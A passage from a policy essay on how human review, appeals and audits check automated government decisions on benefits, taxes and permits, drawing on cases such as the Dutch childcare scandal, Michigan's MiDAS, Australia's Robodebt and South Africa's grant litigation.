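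Dividing the same review time unevenly could work better. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of 2,900 simple files, they have 64,200 seconds left for the other 100, or nearly 11 minutes each. This works if they can tell which 100 files need the time. But under the ICO's draft every case needs meaningful human involvement, and half a minute on a draft denial would be hard to defend. The agency might do better to admit that the simple cases are automated and give those applicants the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Its reviewers could then focus on cases that require a conversation.

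An agency should therefore work out the minutes per case before launch, and again whenever the number of referrals changes. The calculation needs only three figures, which a court, an auditor or a journalist can ask for without understanding the software.

### When the check itself does harm

So far, the official's review has been something applicants should want. But for a person already receiving a benefit, problems can begin when they are chosen for a check.

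For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their claims for childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and officials were not told why an applicant had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for. The authority suspended payments during investigations and demanded large amounts of evidence. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

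Software caused only part of this. Officials and courts applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The model selected which parents faced that treatment. A human official decided each case, but this helped the parents little, because the official did not know why the case had been referred and worked in an organisation that expected to find fraud.

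The Dutch authority's 2024 advice gives criteria for deciding when selection alone is serious enough to need legal protection. Choosing a tax return for a manual check does not change anyone's legal position. Neither the extra time and effort of a light, routine check nor a higher chance that it will reveal a real mistake normally affects a person significantly. But selection can be significant if it raises the risk of serious consequences, if its effects last or recur, or if the agency stores the result and shares it for other purposes. The advice also requires the official to understand how the selection works and how it influences the final decision, which the officials in the childcare cases could not do.

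Britain is testing AI to choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions says the model only selects claims and staff will always make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department credits these reviews with saving £1.7 billion. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error.

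On that figure, 790 of every 1,000 people who go through a review were receiving the right amount. The figure does not measure how well the new model selects, because it covers the whole review programme. A comparison with random selection would help. If random checks found errors in 7 per cent of cases, a rate of 21 per cent would mean that targeted checks found errors three times as often, though most of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong.

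The harm depends on what a review involves. If payments continue, the department asks for one document and the matter ends in a week, 790 unnecessary reviews may be acceptable as a way to find 210 errors. If claimants have to hand over months of bank statements and risk losing their income for a late reply, the reviews do much more harm. The Administrative Fairness Lab also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. People in those groups would then go through more of these reviews, even if officials decided every case correctly.

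The department keeps some selection criteria secret to protect the system from fraud, but it could still tell claimants which part of their claim it wants to check.

### Medicare and contractors who share the savings

A reviewer may also work for a company that earns more when she denies a request. On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, began a programme called WISeR in six states. It uses AI to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article strongly critical of the programme, reports that the contractors running it receive a share of the savings from their denials.

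WISeR formally resembles one-sided automation. Under Medicare's rules for the programme, software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment does not qualify. A doctor can request approval in advance and resubmit an unsuccessful request as often as necessary. A doctor who skips the advance request faces a review of the claim before Medicare pays.

The clinician has the authority to approve a treatment and should have the competence, but her employer makes money when she denies it. Suppose a contractor keeps 10 per cent of what Medicare saves, and a treatment costs $8,000. The contractor earns $800 if a denial stands and nothing if the treatment is approved. It can push the clinician towards denial without ordering it, by setting her targets, deciding how many minutes she gets for each file and choosing whose contract to renew.

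Medicare has a reason to want a check, because doctors who earn a fee for each treatment have the opposite incentive. It has also said it will audit contractors and adjust their payments for quality. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the adjustment. If doctors challenge only one wrongful denial in ten, the contractor would have to lose $8,000 on each overturned denial to cancel the $800 it expects to gain from each wrongful one. A flat fee for each review would avoid this problem, though the contractor would still profit from hurrying.

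The Contrarian's article gives no results from the programme. The most useful results would be how often clinicians reject the software's advice to approve treatment, how often they reject its advice to deny it, and how many denials reviewers outside the company overturn. A count of denials or dollars saved would not show whether a contractor was stopping wasteful treatment or necessary treatment.

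### Hiding the answer and planting mistakes

Agencies disagree about how much of the software's reasoning an official should see. The Dutch authority wants officials to understand how the system influences the decision, while Canada keeps its triage rules from visa officers. Hiding a recommendation prevents it from influencing the official, but may also leave her without facts she needs, as happened to the Dutch childcare officials. She can avoid both problems if she studies the file and records her own view before seeing what the software recommends and why.

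Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, while others had to request it or wait for it. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply showing it with an explanation did. People still followed some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least. Those who enjoy mental effort benefited most, so an agency cannot assume that all its staff would improve equally.

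Doing this for every case would take much of the time the software is supposed to save. An agency could instead hide the recommendation on one file in 20, chosen at random. If officials agree with the software 98 per cent of the time when they see its advice and 80 per cent when they don't, the advice is changing about 18 results in 100. The SCHUFA test requires this evidence, but the agency would still have to examine those files to find out whether the software was correcting the officials or misleading them.

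Planting known mistakes deals with a different weakness, people's tendency to miss things they rarely encounter. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. An official who reads hundreds of correct recommendations before meeting a wrong one has a similar task. Wolfe and colleagues later reduced the misses with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right.

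Airports test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. A benefits office could similarly put copies of old files with wrong recommendations into the queue, without sending any letters, and tell officials afterwards which ones they missed. The share they caught, say 20 out of 50, would directly measure how well the safeguard works, which the override rate cannot do.

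The planted files have to contain the kinds of mistakes the software makes. If each one contains a deposit with an obviously misplaced comma, officials will learn to look for misplaced commas. Files in which the applicant later won an appeal would make a better test.

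## Can review afterwards make up for missing safeguards before the decision?

Even well-trained officials will sign some wrong denials, and a fully automated system issues denials that no official has seen. Governments often answer that people can appeal. Twala records that South Africa's Treasury defended the bank check on grant applicants by arguing that an appeal would help anyone the check wrongly excluded. This argument assumes that people with good cases will appeal, that the appeal body can see what went wrong, and that applicants can manage without the money in the meantime.

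### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Individual review begins when a person objects to a decision, while in system review an agency or auditor examines many decisions to find out how often they are wrong and why.

| Kind of review | Who starts it | What it can correct | What it usually leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the same agency | The person | A mistake in one file, often quickly | A rule that the whole agency applies |
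| Appeal to a tribunal | The person | The result of one case, including how the agency weighed the evidence | Everyone else's case |
| Court case | A person or an organisation | An unlawful decision, or an unlawful rule | Poor decisions that are lawful |
| Random quality sample | The agency | A false belief about the error rate | Wrong decisions outside the sample |
| Audit | An auditor | Faults in data, software or management | Individual results, unless the agency reopens them |

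### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency issues 40,000 denials in a year, and 10,000 of them are wrong. If 10 per cent of the wrongly denied people appeal and 80 per cent of those win, appeals correct 800 errors, or 8 per cent of them. The other 9,200 wrongful denials still stand.

The agency's statistics would not show this. Its tribunal overturned 800 of 40,000 denials, or 2 per cent, so a press office could call the other 98 per cent sound, although only 75 per cent of all denials were. If another 600 people appealed against correct denials and lost, half of all appeals succeeded, and a claimants' group could say that the agency gets half its cases wrong. Neither figure is the error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied.

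More appeals from wrongly denied people would correct more errors than a more accurate tribunal would. If the tribunal decided all 1,000 good appeals correctly, it would correct 1,000 errors. If twice as many wrongly denied people appealed and the tribunal's accuracy stayed the same, it would correct 1,600.

An agency can estimate what share of its denials are wrong by rechecking a random sample of them, which it cannot do from appeals. If it carefully rechecks 400 of the 40,000 denials, it should find about 100 wrong ones. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 4 percentage points, so the agency could estimate that roughly 21 to 29 per cent of its denials were wrong. The margin is much wider for small groups. If only 20 of the 400 files belong to refugees, the margin for refugees would be about 19 points, and the agency would need a separate, larger sample of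 their files.

Reviewing the sample corrects only about 100 cases, 1 per cent of the errors, but it can lead to many more corrections if it reveals a common cause. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong denials counted a one-off gift as income. About 6,000 of the year's 10,000 errors then probably have the same cause, and the agency could search its records for them and reopen the files. Appeals would never reach that many people. But somebody has to order the search, and an agency that has just learned it owes 6,000 people money has a reason to delay it.

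### When the hearing has to come first

New York City gave welfare recipients an informal review before it stopped their aid and a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the hearing had to take place before the city stopped aid. The Court quoted the lower court's reasoning that a welfare recipient is by definition destitute, and that it is unconscionable to cut off someone in "brutal need" without a hearing of some sort first.

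The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the city had to tell recipients its reasons in good time and let them present evidence in person, challenge witnesses and bring their own lawyer. The decision-maker had to give reasons and identify the evidence used. According to the court's summary, the decision-maker also had to be impartial and should not have helped make the decision under review. An automated appeal could easily break this last rule by running the same facts through the same bank check, which is much like having an official hear an appeal against her own decision.

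Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since June 1968. In March 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire about his medical condition, and the agency later concluded that his disability had ended. The court held that he had no right to an evidentiary hearing before payments stopped. Courts still weigh the three factors it set out: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost.

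The majority reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, that the evidence is mostly medical reports, and that a worker who wins later gets back pay. But a final decision took more than a year, and back pay would not have undone the harm Justice Brennan described in his dissent. Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

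The parties also argued over the error rate. Between 3.3 and 58.6 per cent of the agency's decisions were reversed, depending on which decisions they counted. This is the same problem as in the example of the 40,000 denials, and it left the court without a reliable figure for its second factor.

Suppose an American agency finds money for a funeral in the account of a family already on means-tested aid. If the agency stopped the aid, the family's loss would be close to the one in *Goldberg*. A mistake is quite likely, because a bank record shows how much money arrived but not what it was for. Asking the family what the money was for before deciding would remove most of that risk.

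The question would also be cheap to ask. For a rough estimate in South African prices, suppose that asking about a deposit and reading the reply costs R35, and that a wrong denial leaves someone without R370 a month for three months, or R1,110. Asking 1,000 people would then cost R35,000, which is worthwhile if it prevents at least 32 wrong denials. This estimate counts a rand of food money and a rand of office costs equally, but losing the food money does more harm, so the case for asking is stronger than the estimate suggests.

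Both judgments concerned people whose payments had already started. In 1986 the Supreme Court said it had never held that applicants have the same constitutional protection, although lower courts have often given it to them. The distinction makes some sense, because a recipient may have signed a lease counting on the payments. But a first-time applicant with no food at home is in no less need, and may have had even less contact with anyone who could correct the record.

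### Finland's free review

Finland allows automated decisions on the condition that they can be reviewed afterwards. Under section 53f of its Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003, English text), an authority may decide a person's case automatically only if that person can demand a full correction free of charge. The same authority, or one that shares responsibility for the data, handles the request. The condition does not apply when the software grants a claim that affects nobody else.

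Section 53e forbids automated decisions on the request, so a human normally has to decide it, although Finnish Customs may grant such requests automatically. The original decision must also state that it was automated and where to find the authority's published decision to use automation. A person therefore learns that no official has looked at the case and can require an official to look at it without paying a fee or proving that the software was wrong.

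Under *Goldberg*, the family with the funeral deposit would keep its aid until somebody had listened to the explanation, whereas section 53f would allow an authority that could lawfully automate the case to deny it at once and hear the explanation afterwards. The Finnish rule applies more widely, because it covers first applications and every kind of benefit or permit, but it protects people less when they cannot wait.

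Review afterwards also depends on there being a decision to review. The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) explains how Finland's employment authorities automatically issue statements on jobseekers, which unemployment funds use to decide claims. A jobseeker cannot appeal against the statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait for the fund's decision and challenge that. Someone who has just lost their income may struggle to work out which office made the mistake.

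According to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who studied organisations' comments on the draft Finnish legislation, argue more broadly that digital administration turns individuals into its quality controllers. An agency that waits for complaints does leave the checking to the people it has harmed, and only some of them will do it. A separate Finnish statute on information management partly addresses this by requiring systematic quality control. The KEHA Centre has to appoint people to monitor results and correct errors, and for at least five years it must be able to show which rules the software applied to a case. If it searched those records, it could find everyone affected by a faulty rule.

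### Michigan's unread accusations

A right to appeal doesn't help people who don't know about the decision. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. MiDAS sent people a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply in time. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000.

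*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93 per cent. The percentage comes from the agency's later review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement. The rate may have been lower in cases where an official took part.

These people had formal safeguards, including notices from the agency and several levels of appeal. A federal appeals court relied on this in 2023. It reasoned that the program's internal fraud finding did not itself deprive anyone of anything, because the state seized money only months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. The court was deciding whether officials were personally liable, which required a clear breach of established law, so it did not hold that the process was good. But its reasoning shows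 how an unused appeal can help the state in court. For the lead plaintiff in a parallel state case, the finding led the state to intercept his tax refund and take part of his wages.

The software also received little scrutiny in the litigation. As Ho and colleagues explain, the federal judges refused to let the accused sue as one class because their circumstances differed. That left four plaintiffs, and the case came to depend on the exact wording of their notices. Nobody had to explain to the court how the agency could have built a better fraud detector. Checking a sample would have revealed the problem much sooner. If the agency had checked just 50 of the automated findings before sending any letters, it could have expected to find about 47 that were wrong.

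### Robodebt's lost appeals

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even though many people appealed and won. It began as a pilot in 2015, expanded the next year, and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. If a person did not supply payslips or other proof of income, the scheme took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

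Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The student reports everything correctly. The tax record shows A$13,000, which the program averages to A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 without work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar over A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and bills the student A$2,600, although the student owes nothing.

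Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that such averages did not prove a debt. Other tribunal members set aside debts for the same reason. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but did not bind the department in the next case. Hearings at this level were private, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which would have produced a public ruling on whether averaging was lawful. Instead it accepted each ruling and continued to use averages.

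The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court test case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from a legal aid office. In a 2021 judgment, the Federal Court put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid some A$751 million. In 2023 a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the pilot, that averaging did not fit the law.

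The individual appeals therefore worked as designed, and the failure was in what happened to their results. A department that loses several cases on the same legal point should have a fixed time in which to either appeal for a ruling that settles it or stop the practice and reopen similar cases. Publishing the decisions without names would have let lawyers for later claimants cite them. It would also have helped people without lawyers, because a newspaper could have reported that the tribunal kept rejecting the government's calculations.

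### South Africa's appeal without new evidence

South African applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence, and the online application form had not let them upload additional documents.

The organisations that challenged the rules told the appeal court that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals and that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The High Court had found that appeals repeated the same flawed checks (allAfrica, 2026, *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A tribunal that has only the data the software used will mostly agree with the software's decisions, whether they are right or wrong, so the high rejection rate is no evidence that the denials were correct.

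The applicants cited a 2021 study in which a South African research unit estimated, from the age of the unemployment data, that the checks had wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent. The unit thought these people might account for almost all rejections, so the share of rejections that were wrong would have been far higher than 35 per cent. The estimates predate the 2022 rules, but nobody in the case defended the databases as reliable.

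At the hearing, the state conceded that the appeal was too narrow and argued that a wider one would correct the errors of the bank check. Judge Twala disagreed in January 2025, finding that even with new evidence, the delay between application and appeal would be "inordinate" and would harm the applicant. He struck out the word "not" from the rule on appeals, so that applicants may submit new information. He also declared that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes the funeral money.

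The judge accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud. But he declared both the database and the bank checks invalid, which would leave the agency with only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. The organisations had suggested a narrower alternative for the bank check. The agency would report to the court on how it was fixing particular faults, and would ignore the check's results until it had done so. That would have suited the funeral case better, because a bank check is a good way to find a deposit that the agency can then ask the applicant about.

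Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) reports that the state appealed instead of carrying out the ruling, which the organisations say leaves applicants in limbo. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had still not given judgment three months later. GroundUp's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026) reports that a deputy minister told parliament that the Treasury insisted on waiting for the ruling before the government took a permanent income support policy any further. The state had asked for about two years to fix the faults. Judge Twala thought that too long for people who do not know where their next meal will come from, and gave it four months to produce its plans. The appeal has already taken most of the two years the state asked for.

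Applicants may also have to appeal repeatedly. The agency assesses them monthly, so they must appeal each month's denial separately, and a decision can take 60 to 90 days (Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*). Someone wrongly denied in March because of an old employment record may win their appeal in June and find that the same record led to denials in April and May. Correcting the record once would help them more than winning three appeals.

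### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues argue from failures like Michigan's that an agency should have to evaluate any AI system that affects benefits, and that American due process law already implies this. The second *Mathews* factor is the risk of error, and an agency that has never measured its error rate cannot weigh that risk. They build on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who proposed in 1974 that fair treatment in mass programmes depends more on managing quality throughout the agency than on hearings for the few people who request them.

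Their best example is the tax service's telephone line. In 1978 Congress asked its auditors to check whether the tax service gave callers correct answers. The auditors called with test questions and found that about 87 per cent of the answers were right, but only 79 per cent when staff passed a harder question to a specialist. The tax service disliked some of the auditors' methods and built its own system of test calls in 1988, which is still running. By 2023 it reported that 90.4 per cent of answers on tax law were correct.

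The same checks applied to new technology. A pilot of software that guided staff through a caller's problem seemed to improve accuracy by 21 per cent. The auditors objected that nobody had checked whether staff used the software properly, or used it at all, and the White House budget office withheld money until there were better tests. The evaluation had consequences because someone outside the agency controlled the budget, whereas nobody with similar power backed the Robodebt lawyers' warning.

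Requiring agencies to evaluate only AI could protect bad human systems. In Missouri, where the problem was understaffing rather than AI, food stamp applicants had to complete an interview, but some could not get one, and the state then denied their claims for missing it. The wait at one centre was more than two hours. In 2024, a federal court ordered the state to report on its progress. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to compare a new system with the people it would replace, match the effort spent on evaluation to the risk, and keep measuring after the launch. A text scanner might need only spot checks, whereas software that decides claims alone needs tests for bias, field trials and regular comparison with human decisions.

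They are largely right about appeals, because a process that corrects 8 per cent of errors cannot be an agency's main method of quality control. But even an agency with a low error rate owes people reasons for a denial and a way to contest it. If the agency improved its software until only 1 per cent of denials were wrong, and published the proof, the woman with the funeral money still would not know why she was turned down and could not show that she was in the 1 per cent. Reasons also matter to the other 99 per cent, since a person who learns that her income was R30 over the limit can apply again when it falls.

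Ho and colleagues accept part of this. They cite Mashaw's later criticism that courts, by concentrating on accuracy, neglect dignity, transparency and trust, and they want agencies to measure whether claimants understand their rights and are satisfied with the service. Such surveys are useful, but even if most claimants feel respected, a survey does not give a hearing to the one who was ignored. Appeals and audits do different jobs and work best together. Auditors can use successful appeals to decide where to look, and the agency can use audits to decide which closed cases to reopen without waiting for anyone to appeal.

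### What a right to contest has to contain

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban observe in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American proposals for governing AI mostly concern checks on whole systems before anyone uses them. They argue for adding an individual right to challenge decisions, modelled on due process, and note that European data protection law already has such a right.

Kaminski and Urban classify such rights by whether they set precise rules or open standards, and by whether they only provide a procedure or also determine what the person is entitled to. A benefits law could require an official who has not seen the file to answer an objection within 14 days, or it could guarantee "a fair opportunity to object". The precise version is easier to enforce, and a claimant without a lawyer can tell when the agency has broken it. The open version can adapt to cases nobody foresaw,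 but an agency with a backlog will probably interpret it as requiring very little.

The South African judgment illustrates the choice between procedure and substance. Deleting the word "not" gave applicants a procedure, because they could now present the undertaker's receipt. But the receipt could change the result only because "income" no longer included every deposit. Under the old definition, it would have proved only that they had received the money, and they would have lost after a fairer hearing. Anyone designing a right to contest a decision should therefore ask what a claimant could say that would change the result, because if nothing would, the claimant needs a different rule.

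A claimant also needs a notice specific enough for her to answer. A full description of the software would help her less, though her lawyer or an auditor might need it to discover that the check treats every deposit the same way.

### What a later decision can restore

Review works best when the loss is money and the person can wait. An agency can pay a delayed tax refund with interest, cancel a false debt or return what it has seized. Australia repaid most of the Robodebt money. A court can estimate the value of the business a baker lost while her permit was delayed. Even these remedies are incomplete if people must find out for themselves that the agency owes them something.

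Other losses are permanent. A back payment of three months' grant does not feed anyone in the months that have passed. A family that lost its home does not get it back when the tribunal restores the benefit, and a visa that arrives after the birth is too late for grandparents who wanted to be there. The Robodebt commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A wrong approval can also do permanent harm, for example by letting somebody import infectious material. In all these cases the safeguard has to come before the decision takes effect.

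An agency can move some losses from the second group to the first by paying applicants while it reviews their appeals. In the example of the 40,000 denials, 1,600 people appealed, 600 of them without a good case. If each received R370 a month for three months, the agency would spend about R1.8 million, including R666,000 on people who were not entitled to it. The finance ministry could reasonably object that these payments would attract more appeals. If all 30,000 correctly denied applicants appealed, payments to them could reach R33 million. But that amount depends on how long the tribunal takes. If it decided within a month, the maximum would be about R11 million, and applicants with good cases would have their answer two months sooner.

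## Who has to answer for the outcome?

A tribunal can restore someone's grant without finding out who caused the mistake. Who should have to explain the mistake depends on whether the case involved refusal, discretion, escalation or review after the fact. For each of these, the table shows who should answer and which record would let others check the explanation.

| What happened | Who should answer | What they have to explain | Record needed |
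|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agency that set the default outcome | Why the case stopped, and what happened to the claim while nobody was deciding it | Time and cause of the stop, the notice sent, the default outcome and who approved it |
| Discretion | The rule-maker or designer who fixed the choice in advance, or the official who made it on the file | Why they preferred this lawful outcome to the others | The version of the rule in force, the alternatives considered, who approved it and when |
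| Escalation | The official who received the case | What they found out and why they decided as they did | What the screen showed, which documents they opened, how long they had, what they changed |
| Review | The reviewing body | What it examined and whether it could have changed the result | The evidence it accepted, its powers, its reasons, and what the agency did about similar cases |

Without the records, people can easily blame the wrong person. Suppose the software sends the funeral applicant's file to a caseworker, and any file she has not decided after 30 days becomes a denial. If she receives 400 files a month and can properly decide 250, she should answer for those 250, and whoever set the time limit and the staffing should answer for the 150 that lapse. But if she received only 100 files and never opened the applicant's, the failure is probably hers.

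Parliament sometimes sets the default outcome. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Under an amendment from August 2026, a request to reassess someone's support counts as denied if the agency has not decided it within 90 days, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The person can then seek a review instead of applying again. Parliament chose that outcome, but the agency should still have to explain why it did not decide in time.

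### A letter that nobody had read

A court may first have to establish whether anyone made a decision. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, which it had discretion to do. Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, discussed the debt with both men and then typed some details into a template. A computer produced a letter, which went out without Celantano reading it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

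In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter naturally read as settling the whole debt, which would have saved Pintarich about A$318,000, but he lost two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

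Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority and was doing his job, and nothing warned the taxpayer that the letter was a mistake. Kerr compared it to a dictated letter that a typist gets wrong and an official signs without checking. He also thought the legal idea of a decision had to change, because computers were already making decisions without human thought.

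Kerr's test seems fairer to the person who receives the letter, who can read it but cannot know what the official was thinking. The evidence about Celantano's thoughts came from his own testimony, notes and later conduct. Under Kerr's test, a stray sentence in a template could cost the public hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Kerr pointed out that the tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision and that it was entitled to decide again. The office chose not to make that argument, which would at least have required it to accept that it had acted and to explain what went wrong.

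The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success, according to Campbell's (2018) *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

Agencies elsewhere have also disowned their software's messages. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, describes an applicant in Amsterdam who learned from a digital form that they would not receive COVID support. When the applicant objected, the authority replied that the message was not a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled that the message was a decision, so the applicant could challenge it.

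### When a German tax decision is complete

Under section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code, as translated by LawEuro, the decision to issue a fully automated tax notice counts as complete when the automated processing finishes, so nobody has to look for a mental process. If the software finishes on Tuesday night and the notice goes out on Friday, the tax office cannot argue that nobody had made up their mind. A receipt that arrives on Wednesday is probably too late for this decision, and the taxpayer would have to ask for a correction.

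The tax authority answers for the result, whether or not an official has read the return. Each notice must come with instructions on how to challenge it, by when and at which office. Since the rule sets only the time of the decision, the authority also needs a record of the data and program version used to make it.

The German rule covers fully automated processes, so a similar rule might not have helped Pintarich. His letter was only partly automated, because Celantano chose the template and typed in the figures. Agencies produce many letters this way. Kerr's test would work for both partly and fully automated letters, because it depends on what the agency sent and how people would understand it.

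### Naming a person in the statute

Australia's usual solution is to pass a law that lets a computer make a particular kind of decision. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 laws with such provisions, including one for social security that dates from 2001, and acknowledged they were not entirely consistent. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies that these provisions must nominate, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility. The law then treats that person as having made the computer's decision. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of the agency. The note also allows the agency itself to be nominated if it is a separate legal entity, which seems inconsistent with requiring a natural person.

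With this, a court knows whose decision it is reviewing, but it still has no explanation of the decision. A chief executive may be legally responsible for thousands of decisions without having seen any of them, and can explain a particular one only if the system recorded how it reached the result.

The 2026 NDIS bill went further than earlier laws. As introduced, it allowed computer programs to take actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming "a state of mind". That would remove the obstacle that caused Pintarich to lose his case. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) believed that express permission to automate discretion was unprecedented in Australian law. They asked parliament to specify which officers would be legally responsible.

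They also objected that only the agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision under this power, and that the chief executive could not delegate the task and had no duty to consider a request. If 2,000 people a year asked and each file took ten minutes, the chief executive would spend more than eight working weeks on them. Most people would probably get no answer. A caseworker who could correct an obvious error on the spot would be more useful to them than a very senior official who is legally responsible.

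Australia's parliament passed the NDIS amendment bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). One amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026*, 2026). Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one in September, while the government was still consulting on its own version (Kate Chaney MP, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026).

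### Contractors who write the rules

An outside company may have written an agency's software. People accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system sued state officials and two companies, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the companies had "played key roles" in developing and introducing the system.

Cahoo v. SAS shows how long it can take to establish who is responsible. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the due process claim against the officials continue, because the plaintiffs alleged that the state had taken their money without first giving them a meaningful chance to object (Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019)). The officials won in the same court in 2023. Both appeals concerned the officials' liability, so neither settled what the companies owed to the people accused through their software.

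MiDAS treated certain multiple-choice answers as fraud, along with failure to return the questionnaire, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). If a state official asked for such a rule in writing, that official should have to justify it. If a contractor proposed it and the agency accepted it, both should have to justify it. If a programmer added it by mistake, the contractor should explain the mistake, and the agency should explain why its tests missed it. A signed specification, the test results and a history of changes to the code would show which of these happened.

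The claimant should not have to work out who is responsible before getting a remedy. A contractor usually cannot reopen a claim or pay a benefit, so the agency has to answer to the claimant and can then pursue the contractor for its share. Courts have been unsympathetic to organisations that blame their tools. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case that Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

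Private ownership can also block access to the records. Conticelli found that American law generally favours the companies that create government algorithms over people who want to see how they work, whereas Italian courts treat commercial confidentiality as secondary. An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by reserving the right in its contract to disclose the rule, data and test results behind any decision about a person.

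### The moral crumple zone

The official who handled the case is much easier to find than the person who designed the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in the official's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

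One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe the valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

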